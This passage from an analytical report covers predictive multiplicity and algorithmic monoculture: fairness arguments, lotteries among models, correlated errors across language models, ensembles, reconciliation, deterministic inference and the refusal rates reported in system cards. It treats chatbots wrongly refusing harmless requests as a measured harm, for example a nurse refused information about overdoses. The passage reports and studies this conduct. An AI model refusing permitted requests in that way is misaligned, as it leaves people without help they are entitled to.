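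On this definition, predictive multiplicity does not make decisions arbitrary. Jain, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Allocation Multiplicity*, point out that a model in the Rashomon set serves the decision maker's purposes about as well as any other, although they think that relying on a single model can be unfair for other reasons. Part of the disagreement is about what "arbitrary" means, since Gomez and colleagues use it for unjustified choices during a model's development and accept that this may not match its use in ethics or law.

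Creel and Hellman's argument works best for private parties who may choose on almost any ground. It works less well for those who owe people reasons for their decisions, such as courts and some companies. US credit law, for example, requires lenders to justify turning down a loan. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, describe the worry that a bank would find this harder if an equally accurate model would have approved the applicant.

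The exception for announced criteria may also cover platforms that publish content rules and AI developers that publish model specifications, since both have told people which criteria they will use. Someone who follows those rules and still gets blocked can complain that the company did not do what it said. This complaint does not depend on multiplicity, since it would be just as valid if a careless moderator had made the mistake.

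### The same exclusion everywhere

Creel and Hellman think arbitrary decisions are morally different when many decision makers use the same tool. A person whom one employer rejects for a silly reason can apply to the next. If every employer in the sector uses the same software, they will all reject the applicant for that reason. Exclusion on that scale can seriously damage someone's life, so it needs a justification. An arbitrary tool has none, and even a useful tool may not have a strong enough one.

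Researchers use the term monoculture when many decision makers' models give the same decisions, including the same errors. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) recounts the case of Kyle Behm, who was repeatedly rejected for jobs. He eventually learned that all the firms were using the same hiring algorithm, which had apparently marked him down because of a mental health condition. Jain, Creel and Wilson report that more than 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same vendor, HireVue, for automated hiring tools.

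Gomez and colleagues share the usual worry about multiplicity, that conflict between equally good models is a source of harm. Creel and Hellman think such conflict can protect people, because someone misclassified by one model may get a better result from another.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that monoculture doesn't necessarily exclude more people. If 100 candidates compete for 90 jobs, ten will end up without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. Even when every firm ranks the candidates identically, a candidate rejected by one firm can be hired by another, because once the first firm has hired the top-ranked candidate, the second hires the runner-up.

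Firms that use separate algorithms can also exclude people. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The first hires A and the second hires C, so B gets no job despite ranking second on both lists. Whether monoculture is more likely to shut out a whole ethnic group depends on what one assumes about the algorithms. If every available algorithm puts some group at the bottom, monoculture is more likely to shut out a whole group. If none does, only a mixture of algorithms could leave an entire group without jobs.

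This reply is strong for jobs, but it assumes that the number of places is fixed and that each candidate takes only one. Hedden and Raghavan contrast this with film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor, and accept that monoculture would probably exclude more people there. Moderation and refusals are like the awards in this respect. Allowing one post does not use up a place, so if every platform uses the same filter, none has a vacancy to fill with a post the filter rated lower.

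### Whether a lottery would be fairer

Creel and Hellman suggest building many equally good classifiers and picking one at random for each decision. Jain, Creel and Wilson defend this kind of lottery in more detail. They start from the philosopher John Broome's idea that people can have claims to a good, based on need, merit or desert. If two patients have equal claims to one kidney, simply giving it to one of them ignores the other's claim, whereas a lottery gives both a chance.

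Broome extends this to unequal claims. If two patients need the same kidney, and one has a 51% chance of surviving and the other 49%, it seems harsh to give the second no chance of getting it. He would therefore hold a weighted lottery, in which a stronger claim brings a better chance. Jain, Creel and Wilson add that a model only estimates the strength of people's claims, so always choosing the highest scores means always making the same mistakes.

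The philosopher Brad Hooker objected that a weighted lottery can be very unfair, because a patient with a 1% chance of survival might win over one with a 99% chance. Jain, Creel and Wilson accept this point and suggest giving some places to the people with the strongest claims and holding a lottery only among the uncertain cases.

They tested the idea on Swiss unemployment records. The task was to choose a quarter of the people for help with finding work, aiming for those who would otherwise stay unemployed for at least a year. They trained 11 models on different samples of the data. People ranked in the top quarter by all 11 models got help automatically. Those ranked there by only some models entered a lottery, with better chances if more models had ranked them there. With one type of model, the lottery allocated 32% of the places. The share of places that went to people who did stay unemployed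 fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%. The drop was small because the models barely distinguished between the people in the lottery.

Hedden and Raghavan are not convinced that fairness requires weighted lotteries. They note that Broome gives no real argument for them beyond finding them plausible. Job candidates differ in merit, and fairness may simply require hiring the best ones. Even if Broome is right, spreading chances more widely can make a decision less fair. If the ideal chances for two candidates are 90% and 10%, giving the job to the stronger candidate outright (100% and 0%) is closer to that ideal than tossing a coin (50% each).

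Choosing at random among good models may also fail to help the people it is meant for. Jain, Wang and colleagues imagine ten people, six of them qualified, competing for five places. A model that selects four qualified people and one unqualified person has made one of 60 equally useful selections (15 ways to choose the four, times four ways to choose the fifth). The models in the Rashomon set may produce only a few of those 60. If the data make a qualified person look risky, every good model may reject them, and a lottery among the models then gives them no chance. In a healthcare case study, the researchers found that the same people could still miss out across the good models they sampled.

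A training seed resembles a lottery, but the platform draws only once, and the result applies to everybody. Ganesh and colleagues make a related distinction between randomness that a developer controls for a purpose and arbitrariness that nobody controls.

The argument for lotteries also applies only to some decisions. Jain, Creel and Wilson reject lotteries for criminal justice, because one defendant's guilt does not depend on the claims of others. Similarly, whether a post or chat request is harmful does not depend on other people's posts or requests. A platform can allow every harmless post, so it has no scarce good to share out, and the argument for lotteries gives it no reason to decide borderline posts by lot.

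### What the public thinks

The public seems to dislike lotteries between models. Meyer and colleagues surveyed US adults and analysed 358 responses. Each person read about an AI system for one of eight decisions, from detecting tumours to removing fake online reviews, and rated its fairness. They rated the system again after learning that a second model agreed with human experts just as often but sometimes contradicted the first.

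The average rating did not change measurably, but two of the ratings in it moved slightly in opposite directions. On a seven-point scale, people's confidence in the system's decisions fell by 0.12 points, while their sense that it was appropriate to use the system rose by 0.13 points.

Meyer and colleagues then asked people to choose between pairs of methods for settling a disagreement between the two models. People chose a human expert 79.5% of the times this option appeared, and random selection 27.9% of the time. They also disliked keeping the first model's decision, which is what most developers do now, though they usually preferred it to random selection. That preference is slightly odd, because a person who deals with the system only once has no more reason to expect a good result from the first model than from random selection. The researchers suggest that people may value a predictable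 system, or may imagine dealing with it repeatedly.

The questions were hypothetical, and no respondents learned that the models disagreed about their own case. Meyer and colleagues expect that learning this would have lowered the fairness ratings. The survey can't settle whether multiplicity is unfair, but it shows that a company which handles conflicts by lottery would probably have to explain why.

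### Unequal conflict rates between groups

Gomez and colleagues argue that an algorithm is discriminatory if multiplicity differs between groups, because people with the same rights then receive unequal protection. This is a strong claim, since conflict rates can differ between groups even when error rates are the same.

Suppose a platform has ten equally good filters, each of which mislabels 10 of the 100 posts by members of group A and 10 of the 100 posts by members of group B. The filters all make the same ten mistakes on group A's posts, so none of those posts receives conflicting labels. But no two filters make the same mistake on group B's posts, so every one of those posts gets a different label from one filter than from the other nine.

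This hardly seems like discrimination against group B, because ten posts from each group get the wrong label whichever filter the platform uses. Someone who thinks each member's chance of error matters might even say that group B is better off, because its members share the risk equally, while in group A the same ten posts get the wrong label under every filter.

Group B does have a different complaint, which is that the platform is making avoidable errors about its posts. Nine of the ten filters are right about each of these posts, so a majority vote would correct every mistake, though it would do nothing for group A. A vote would not reliably help if the filters split evenly. A high conflict rate is a reason to check whether a group is suffering avoidable errors, but it does not by itself establish discrimination.

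US law already takes avoidable harm into account. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a company whose practice disadvantages a protected group can defend it by showing that the business needs it. As Jain, Wang and colleagues explain, the company may still be liable if another practice would serve the same purpose with less discrimination. When many equally accurate models exist, one of them may well treat the group better. Jain, Wang and colleagues also warn that a model that looks fairer on one population may be less fair on another.

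Equal average error can hide a more familiar kind of unfairness. If a filter mostly errs by removing one group's harmless posts and leaving up abuse aimed at another, the two groups may have the same error rate but suffer different harms. Both could object to this even if every good model made the same decisions.

### Refused requests, removed posts and denied loans

A denied loan can stop someone from buying a home. Removing a post prevents its author from saying something on that platform and others from reading it. A chatbot's refusal usually does less harm, because the user can rephrase the request, try again, search the web or use another company's chatbot. The company is also declining to write something itself, and people generally don't have a right to make others write for them.

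Refusals can still matter, because Article 19 protects seeking and receiving information as well as expressing opinions, and a nurse who asks about overdoses may need the answer quickly. The harm grows as people come to rely on chatbots for things they used to look up elsewhere. A bank that wrongly turns down a good applicant can lend the money to someone else, but when a chatbot wrongly refuses the nurse, nobody else gets a better answer as a result.

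Wrongly granting a request also has different consequences in lending and in chatbots. A bank that lends to someone who cannot repay loses its own money, whereas a chatbot's instructions for making a weapon may lead to harm to people who never used it. A developer assessing its refusals therefore has to consider those people as well as fairness to users. If users can turn to another chatbot, a wrongful refusal is less serious for them, but they can also get around a justified one more easily.

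### Five providers with the same error rate

Suppose five companies each offer a chatbot that refuses 5% of harmless requests and answers 5% of harmful ones. If a user sends each request to all five, the results depend on whether the chatbots make the same mistakes.

If five chatbots each have a 5% error rate on both harmless and harmful requests, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five refuse a harmless request is 0.05⁵, or about one in 3.2 million. The chance that at least one answers a harmful request is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. If their errors are identical, both chances are 5%, the same as for a single chatbot.

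| How the errors fall | All five refuse a harmless request | At least one answers a harmful request |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.00003% | 22.6% |
| Only on borderline requests | 0.31% | 9.7% |
| Identically | 5% | 5% |

The middle row shows the case where a tenth of the requests of each kind are borderline. Each chatbot makes mistakes on half of these, independently of the other chatbots, and on none of the rest, so its overall error rate is still 5%.

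Monoculture therefore hurts honest users but helps contain harmful requests. When all systems make the same errors, one harmless request in 20 gets no answer anywhere, but the share of harmful requests that succeed somewhere falls by more than three quarters. Which effect matters more depends on the subject. Many people would accept a few more improper answers about copyright to avoid shutting out honest users, but few would accept them about biological weapons.

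Users' persistence also matters, since a nurse may give up after two refusals while someone planning an attack may try every chatbot available. If two chatbots' errors are independent, both would refuse a harmless request only 0.25% of the time, so even an impatient honest user benefits from having a second one to try.

*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that language models produce less varied output than their training data. It warns that making the output more varied without great care could spread harmful ideas or toxic content.

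### How similar the models' mistakes are

In *Monoculture or Multiplicity*, Gorecki and Hardt (2025) looked for both monoculture and multiplicity in 50 language models, including open models with 1 to 141 billion parameters and leading commercial ones. The models made predictions about people in six tasks, each with four versions of the prompt. The results fell between the two extremes, since the models resembled one another but rarely all rejected the same person. Changing the prompt also produced some variety in a single model's predictions.

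However, rejection by all 50 models is a demanding test. Five of the models might all reject someone whom one of the other 45 would accept, so a person with only five options could face unanimous rejection much more often than these results suggest.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found more cause for concern. They compared over 350 models on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions and on a résumé-screening task. Two accurate models agree on most questions because both are right, so the researchers counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On one leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time. Wrong answers picked at random would have matched a third of the time on questions with four options and a ninth of the time on questions with ten.

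The larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. If this trend has continued, users may gain less from switching between chatbots as the chatbots improve. Ganesh and colleagues suggest that separate developers end up with similar models partly because many of their choices follow convention.

This measure does not apply directly to refusals. When models can only refuse or answer, two models that are both wrong about a request must have made the same decision. The useful figure is how often both are wrong about the same request. Wang and Song's hate-speech test, in which four models all mislabelled the same 26 sentences, suggests that this overlap can be large, but it tested labels rather than refusals.

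Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argue that such findings depend heavily on how much agreement one expects in the first place. In the simplest baseline, two independent models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ should both be right or both be wrong on this share of questions:

expected agreement = p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂).

If two models are each 80% accurate and make errors independently, they agree on 68% of questions with two possible answers. Now suppose half of the questions are easy and both models always get them right, while each model independently gets 60% of the hard ones right. Both are still 80% accurate, but they agree on 76% of the questions. The extra eight points come entirely from the difference in difficulty between the questions.

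Jo and colleagues analysed the same two leaderboards with a method from educational testing that estimates both each question's difficulty and each model's ability. Much of the apparent monoculture disappeared, and some strong positive correlations became slightly negative.

This does not prove that the models are independent, because the method estimates difficulty from the models' own answers. If all the models fail the same questions because of a shared weakness, those questions will look hard. The researchers found almost no excess correlation between OpenAI's models when they analysed them alone. It appeared only after they added models from other companies. They also proved that a flexible enough baseline can make any pattern of agreement look like independence. For the leaderboard of 72 prominent models, they could not tell whether there was little monoculture or so much that the method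 could not detect it.

Why the chatbots make the same errors hardly matters to someone they all refuse. In the middle row of the table, the five chatbots' errors are independent once the difficulty of the request is taken into account, so a baseline that allows for difficulty would show no monoculture. Yet all five refuse a harmless request 10,000 times as often as they would if their errors were fully independent. The reason matters more to anyone trying to fix the problem. If the chatbots share errors because their developers used the same data and methods, a more varied market would help. If some harmless requests look dangerous to any model given only the text, a sixth chatbot of the same quality would still refuse half of them.

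## Methods for making decisions consistent

A developer can reduce the effect of chance on its own chatbot, though it cannot control whether the chatbot makes the same mistakes as its competitors' chatbots. If decisions depend on the training seed, the developer can train several models and combine them. If a single model's answers vary, the developer can change how the model generates them or train it to treat similar requests alike.

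### Majority votes

The simplest method is to train several models with different seeds and give each case the label that most of them predict. Five models take about five times as much compute to train and run as one.

Suppose a platform could retrain its filter as often as it liked, and 14% of the copies would block a certain post. This is the typical split that Gomez and colleagues found on contested texts. With a single copy, the post has a 14% chance of being blocked. With five independently trained copies, it is blocked only if at least three of them vote to block it, which has a probability of

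10 × 0.14³ × 0.86² + 5 × 0.14⁴ × 0.86 + 0.14⁵ ≈ 0.022.

If 45% of the copies would block the post, the same calculation gives 41%.

| Models voting | Chance that a 14% minority wins | Chance that a 45% minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 45% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 41% |
| 15 | 0.04% | 35% |
| 101 | Practically zero | 16% |

Voting therefore makes decisions much more consistent when most copies agree, but helps little when they are evenly split. On the first post, two single copies would conflict 24% of the time, compared with 4% for two separately trained groups of five. On the second post, voting in groups of five lowers the conflict rate only from 49.5% to 48%.

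Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, offer a way to decide how many models are enough. They studied stacking, which adds up the scores of k models using weights fitted to the data. They measured disagreement as the average squared difference between the scores of two systems built separately in this way, and proved that

expected disagreement ≤ 4 × (Rₖ − R₂ₖ),

where Rₖ is the expected squared error with k models and R₂ₖ the error with twice as many. The idea behind the proof is that when two systems disagree, combining them cancels some of their errors. If doubling the number of models hardly reduces the error, the two systems cannot disagree much.

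A developer can keep doubling the number of models in a system until the error on held-out data levels off. If the error falls only from 0.160 to 0.158 between 16 and 32 models, the expected disagreement between two 16-model systems is at most 0.008, or a typical difference of about 0.09 in their scores. This works even if the models are inaccurate. But the limit applies only to scores, so two systems can still make opposite decisions on posts near the threshold.

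### Ensembles that abstain

Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, propose an ensemble of models that abstains when the vote is too close. They compare the votes for the two most popular labels and test whether coin flips could plausibly have produced a split that uneven. At the 5% significance level, the ensemble returns a label only if ten models split at least 9 to 1, or twenty models at least 15 to 5. For any case, the chance that it returns a different label from the one most retrained models would predict is at most 5%.

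On the post that 14% of copies would block, a ten-model ensemble would abstain about 42% of the time and a twenty-model ensemble about 5%. On the post that 45% would block, a twenty-model ensemble would still abstain about 94% of the time.

Black and colleagues tested selective ensembles on seven datasets, mostly from finance and medicine. Single models trained with different seeds gave conflicting labels to between 3.7% and 57% of test cases, depending on the dataset. Selective ensembles of ten models never gave conflicting labels, but they abstained on 2.6% to 5.9% of cases in six of the datasets and on 29% in the seventh, a small set of German loan records. With twenty models, the abstention rate fell to between 1.4% and 3.6% in the six datasets and to 16.5% for the loans.

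The absence of conflicts is limited evidence of consistency, because a case does not count as a conflict if one ensemble decides it and another abstains. Five-model ensembles also had no conflicts, but only because they abstained on every case. Even a unanimous vote of five has a 6.25% chance of arising from coin flips, above the 5% limit. Chance can still affect who gets a decision. On the 14% post, two ten-model ensembles would differ about half the time over whether to abstain.

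Models that assign the same label may still rely on different features. On the German loan data, Black and colleagues found that single models had fewer than two of their five most important features in common, on average. Combining models roughly doubled the agreement between explanations on the study's main measures. Consistent explanations matter to a lender that has to tell applicants why it turned them down.

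### Estimating stability from one model

Training ten or twenty large models may be too expensive. Hamman, Dissanayake and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Prediction Consistency Under Fine-Tuning Multiplicity in Tabular LLMs*, estimate from a single model which of its decisions would survive retraining. They fine-tuned language models on data such as credit records, after turning each row of the table into sentences. To score a decision, they make 30 slightly altered copies of the input's embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, and run the model on each. Then

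stability = average confidence on the altered copies − average change in confidence,

where confidence is the probability that the model gives to its original label. Suppose a model is 90% confident about a loan applicant. If its confidence averages 85% on the altered copies and typically changes by 5 points, the stability is 0.80. If it averages 60% and typically changes by 30 points, the stability is only 0.30.

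The method works because these models have irregular decision boundaries, with small pockets where the label flips. The pockets move when the random seed changes, so a case near a pocket in the first model may fall inside a pocket in the next.

Hamman and colleagues checked the scores against 40 models fine-tuned with different seeds. In one test on income data, the stability score had an absolute correlation of 0.96 with pairwise disagreement, compared with 0.62 for the model's ordinary confidence. On the German loan data, the stability score did slightly worse than confidence, at 0.54 against 0.57. Training and evaluating 100 models on the income data took about 551 minutes, while the stability method took about 24 minutes.

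Under certain assumptions about how the fine-tuned models vary, a high score guarantees that other good models will probably agree, but they might also agree when the score is low. In a larger test on hospital records, 20% of predictions were confident but had low stability scores. Hamman and colleagues did not retrain the models to check how many of these predictions would have changed.

Banerjee and colleagues found that one model is often not enough. They measure how far the average score of several models lies from the threshold, and subtract how much the individual models' scores change when the input changes slightly:

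consistency = |average score − 0.5| − average change in the models' scores.

This measure tracked disagreement among 100 retrained models more closely than the score of Hamman and colleagues did, and most of the improvement from adding models came in going from one to five. But the comparison may be unfair to the older score, because some cases on which nearly all the models agreed had stability scores close to 0. Such low scores are very unlikely if the score is calculated for the label the model predicts, as Hamman and colleagues intended.

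### Sending contested cases to people

Developers can pass doubtful cases to human reviewers. Banerjee and colleagues tested this on a task in which a small language model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. Cases with low consistency scores went to a person, and the system decided the rest. With one model, about 40% of the system's errors went unreviewed. This fell to about 25% with three models and 15% with all 100. Using ten models gave most of the improvement.

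Their rule for setting the threshold allowed the share of referred cases to exceed the system's error rate by up to 15 percentage points. The 100-model system was wrong on about 17% of cases, so up to 32% could go to reviewers. For a platform with a million posts a day, that could mean up to 320,000 daily reviews. Finding the contested cases may take far fewer resources than reviewing them, since Frohnapfel and colleagues conclude that a small set of models is enough if the models' training data and settings vary.

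The test also assumed that reviewers are always right. In *Guarding with Judgment*, two people chose different actions for about one item in seven, and contested cases are likely to be harder than average. Without a clear policy, referral may only replace disagreement between models with disagreement between people.

A fixed rule for contested cases avoids that problem. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo propose using the lowest of an inmate's 78 risk scores. They compared this rule with ensembling, choosing a model at random, and using the highest score, and found that it had the best balanced accuracy across reoffenders and non-reoffenders. They describe it as a built-in appeal, because inmates automatically get what a successful objection would have won them. Each score also comes from one readable scoring system, which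 makes it easier to explain than an ensemble's score. However, two inmates may be judged by different systems.

A similar rule for moderation would allow any post that at least one good filter allows. This protects authors, but the rule becomes more lenient with every filter added. If ten filters each have an independent 5% chance of allowing a certain harmful post, the chance that at least one allows it is about 40%.

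### Reconciling models that disagree

A vote leaves the models themselves unchanged. Reconciliation corrects them instead, using cases whose outcomes are known. Aaron Roth and colleagues introduced the Reconcile algorithm in 2023, and *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making* (2024) sets out its steps. It starts with two models that estimate probabilities:

1. Find the cases on which the two estimates differ by more than a chosen amount, and separate those where the first model is higher from those where the second is higher.
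2. In each group, compare both models' average estimates with the actual outcomes.
3. Choose the model and group with the largest error, taking the size of the group into account, and shift that model's estimates to match the average outcome.
4. Repeat until few cases with a large difference remain.

Suppose two models disagree about 100 of 1,000 people. The first model's estimates of their risk of reoffending average 70% and the second's average 30%, but 40 of the 100 reoffended. The first model is further off, so the algorithm lowers its estimates for this group by 30 points. Its Brier score, the average squared error of its probabilities, falls by 0.1 × 0.3², or 0.009. Every correction reduces this error, so the process must eventually stop.

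Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, ran the algorithm 4,517 times on pairs of models trained on five common datasets. It always finished within seven rounds, although the theory allowed for at least 344. In nearly all cases, no disagreements remained on the test data. But they counted a disagreement only when two estimates differed by more than 20 percentage points, so estimates of 45% and 60% counted as agreement even though they fall on opposite sides of a 50% threshold.

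To reconcile more than two models, Behzad and colleagues took them one after another in random order, and the order affected the result. On one dataset, two orders gave final errors of 0.155 and 0.146. On the COMPAS data, ambiguity and discrepancy after reconciliation differed by more than 0.1 between some orders. A developer who picks the order at random is therefore still making an arbitrary choice.

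Reconciliation had a lower Brier score than a majority vote, but a vote gives only 0 or 1, and the Brier score penalizes those estimates heavily when they are wrong. On a task where the researchers averaged the models' estimates instead of counting votes, averaging did much better than reconciliation.

Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, deal with the order by always starting with the pairs that disagree most. Their version moves the less accurate model partly towards the true outcomes and partly towards the average of all the models. It keeps a correction only if it reduces the error on held-out data, and then applies it to new cases where the same two models disagree in the same direction. They also tested two other corrections:

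- Local patching looks at known cases similar to the new one. If a model's estimates for most of them are too high, or too low, it adjusts the model's estimate for the new case.
- Outlier correction changes the labels of known cases that the good models, on average, confidently contradict. The developer can then retrain on the corrected data.

They tested all three methods on sets of 25 good models for four prediction tasks. Pairwise reconciliation reduced the disagreement rate by 91% to 99.8% and changed accuracy by between −0.7% and +2.6%. Local patching reduced disagreement by only 19% to 40% and lost some accuracy on every task. Outlier correction did not reliably reduce disagreement on its own.

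These are large gains, but Haghighat and colleagues counted two estimates as disagreeing if they were more than five percentage points apart, even if both led to the same decision. They also reported no reduction for majority voting, because they measured disagreement between the 25 underlying models, which a vote does not alter. It would be fairer to build each system twice, using a new set of models each time, and count how many final decisions changed.

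Outlier correction also poses a risk to small groups. If every good model misclassifies a harmless post because the training data contained few posts like it, the post's correct label looks like an outlier. Changing that label would strengthen the models' agreement on the wrong answer.

### Making a chatbot repeat its decisions

Lowering the temperature usually makes a language model's refusals more repeatable, but the most likely token does not always lead to the most likely decision. Suppose a model starts its reply with "I can't" 30% of the time, "Sorry" 30% of the time and "Sure" 40% of the time. When sampled, it refuses 60% of the time, but at temperature zero it always starts with "Sure". A developer could instead sample several replies and follow the majority decision, although this takes more compute and, as with voting between models, helps little when the split is nearly even.

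Setting the temperature to zero also leaves the rounding differences that arise when a server processes requests together, but batch-invariant computation removes them. A kernel is a small program that a chip runs for one operation, such as multiplying matrices. A batch-invariant kernel gives a token the same result regardless of the batch's size or the token's position in it (*CoRun*, 2026). A chatbot that samples its words also needs a fixed sampling seed to reproduce its output exactly.

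The drawback has been speed. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the kernels that Thinking Machines Lab published in 2025 made a small Qwen model give identical outputs in 1,000 runs, but added about 61.5% overhead. The developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, later reduced this to about 34%. *LLM-42* also reports that a single request that needed a repeatable answer slowed its whole batch by 56%.

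Newer methods avoid much of this slowdown. *LLM-42* generates text at normal speed and, only for requests that need a repeatable answer, checks it and redoes any part that fails. *CoRun* relies on the fact that most fast kernels already give consistent results when every batch has the same shape. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) also keeps the fast kernels but fixes the few batch-dependent values that determine which kernel the software uses. On models with up to 70 billion parameters, it took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as the standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing deterministic modes.

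Most users would hardly notice the effect on refusals, because batching changed only about one in 600 safety decisions in Kadadekar's first experiment. Testers benefit most, because they can reproduce a disputed refusal exactly.

Fixing the random seed doesn't justify the model's decision. If a model refuses a harmless request half the time, a fixed seed makes it either always refuse or always answer. Users then can't get a different result by resending the same words, but if the fixed response is harmful, everyone who sends those words gets it.

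### Training for consistency across wordings and updates

Users can still get a different decision by rewording a request. Consistency training tries to prevent this by giving the model several versions of each request and penalising it when its decisions differ:

training loss = error on the correct decisions + λ × difference between wordings.

A larger λ puts more weight on consistency. Training takes longer because the model has to process every version, but the result is a single model that takes no more compute to run than before.

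Consistency training can fail if the rewording changes the meaning. "How do I kill a Python process?" and "How do I kill a python?" look similar but may call for different answers. The training data therefore needs similarly worded requests that deserve different decisions, like the matched pairs that López-Ávila and colleagues used to reduce over-refusal. Consistency training also doesn't ensure that two training runs reach the same decision, because one model could refuse every version of a request while the other answers them all.

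A similar penalty can limit the number of decisions that change in an update. Eaton and colleagues note that changes which bring no gain in accuracy can needlessly disrupt systems built around the earlier model. To discourage them, the developer trains the new model partly on the correct labels and partly on the old model's outputs:

training loss = (1 − λ) × error on the correct labels + λ × distance from the old model.

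If an update corrects six old mistakes but makes four new ones, it changes ten decisions. Correcting two mistakes and changing nothing else would raise accuracy just as much. A moderate penalty weight λ pushes training towards the smaller change. If λ is too high, the new model repeats the old one's mistakes, which is dangerous when the update is meant to fix a safety problem. The developer could apply the penalty only to cases the old model got right.

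### Consistent decisions that are wrong or unequal

A chatbot that refuses everything is perfectly consistent across seeds, wordings and versions, and it never complies with a harmful request, but it is useless. An improvement in consistency therefore means little unless over-refusal and harmful compliance stay the same or fall.

If a chatbot refuses whenever its selective ensemble abstains, it can refuse harmless requests more often than a single model would. For example, if 14% of retrained copies would refuse a harmless request, a ten-model ensemble would abstain about 42% of the time, tripling the chance of refusal. The developer could have the chatbot answer when the ensemble abstains, but that would be risky for subjects such as biological weapons.

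Abstention may also affect some groups more than others. Black and colleagues report abstention rates only for whole datasets, but Gomez and colleagues found that conflict rates depend on which group a text targets. If a platform holds posts for review when models disagree, people who write about some subjects may therefore have to wait more often than others.

Whether it is unfair to send one group's posts to review more often depends on what happens during the review. If 5% of one group's posts and 15% of another's wait a day for a decision, the second group's posts are delayed three times as often, even if the final decisions are equally accurate. If the review takes a minute and corrects mistakes that the filter would have made, the second group may benefit more from it.

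## Whether AI developers should report predictive multiplicity

Outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer has made its model's decisions more consistent, because only the developer can compare the released model with copies trained with other random seeds. Some researchers think developers should publish the results of this comparison.

### What developers publish now

Leading developers release a system card with each major model, a document that describes how they tested it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, gives two rates that resemble harmful compliance and over-refusal. Anthropic sent the model harmful and benign prompts covering 16 policy areas in seven languages, then counted how often the model avoided helping with a harmful request and how often it refused a benign one. It tested the model through the API, the interface that other companies'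 software uses, and on claude.ai, where Anthropic adds its own system prompt.

| Model and setting | Harmless responses to harmful prompts | Refusals of benign prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, API | 94.67% (± 0.73%) | 0% |
| Fable 5.1, claude.ai | 99.53% (± 0.08%) | 0.34% (± 0.06%) |
| Opus 5, API | 96.34% (± 0.16%) | 0.09% (± 0.02%) |
| Opus 5, claude.ai | 98.54% (± 0.14%) | 0.47% (± 0.08%) |

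All the Fable 5.1 results come from its final snapshot, the weights saved at the end of training, so their ± figures cannot include differences between training runs.

The rates limit how much equally good copies could conflict on these prompts. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 gave a harmful response to 0.47% of the harmful prompts, so another copy with the same rate could conflict with it on at most 0.94% of them. For the benign prompts, the limit is 0.68%. Through the API, the limits are about 10.7% for harmful prompts and zero for benign ones. These limits cover only harmful responses and refusals of benign requests. If one copy flatly refuses a harmful request and another offers safe advice on the same subject, both responses count as harmless.

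A test on which a model refuses almost nothing is also poorly suited to finding conflicts. Opus 5 refused 0.09% of Anthropic's benign prompts through the API, but 790 of the 7,664 requests in Jordan's collection, or about 10%. Jordan's collection included controversial and some harmful requests, so the two figures are consistent. But equally good copies of the model could disagree on a far larger share of Jordan's requests than of Anthropic's.

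Anthropic also ran these tests without the safeguards it uses in production, such as the classifiers that block requests about cyberattacks. It expects those classifiers to keep blocking some benign or borderline requests. A security student may therefore get a refusal from a product whose model refused none of the benign test prompts.

In its announcements for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model improves on the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol both in handling unsafe requests safely and in avoiding unnecessary refusals. On a set of cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol 59%. If each model made one decision per request, they decided differently on at least 32.5% of the requests and possibly on as many as 49.5%, which would mean that Sol refused every request that Astra answered.

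OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) notes in its change log that a lack of observed failures in the company's alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. A lack of failures in one model's tests also does not establish that models from other training runs are reliable.

System cards also tend to include little information about how many times the developer trained the model. The training summary for Fable 5.1 describes where the data came from and how Anthropic cleaned it, but doesn't mention seeds or repeated runs. Anthropic released the next version ten weeks later (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful differences between the new version's training summary and earlier ones.

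### How the EU AI Act might require more

Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that reporting predictive multiplicity would be one way to comply with the rules for high-risk systems in the European Union's AI Act, although the Act does not mention it. High-risk systems include AI used in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI used for purposes such as hiring, education and access to essential services.

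Their argument combines three articles:

- Article 15 requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy". The European Commission has told the bodies writing the technical standards that accuracy here means how well a system does the task it was designed for. The share of correct predictions is only one possible measure.
- Article 11, together with Annex IV, requires the provider (the company that develops the system) to give authorities technical documentation, including its accuracy for "specific persons".
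- Article 13 requires the provider to give similar information to deployers, the organisations that use the system.

Frohnapfel and colleagues conclude that overall accuracy is not enough and propose the conflict ratio as a measure of performance for a single person.

A provider cannot calculate this ratio in advance, because it does not know who will apply. Frohnapfel and colleagues suggest keeping a small number of alternative models, so that the employer can run them on each new application, see how much they disagree, and have a person review the contested cases. They concede that this goes beyond what the Act requires of deployers. The method works with any kind of model and needs only retraining, so an auditor might be able to use it too.

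The argument is weakest where it moves from "specific persons" to a score for every individual. The full phrase in both provisions is "specific persons or groups of persons", but the paper's quotations leave out the last four words. A provider could reasonably argue that it complies by reporting accuracy for women, older people and other groups. Article 13 also requires this information only "when appropriate", and the Act does not specify which persons a provider should assess.

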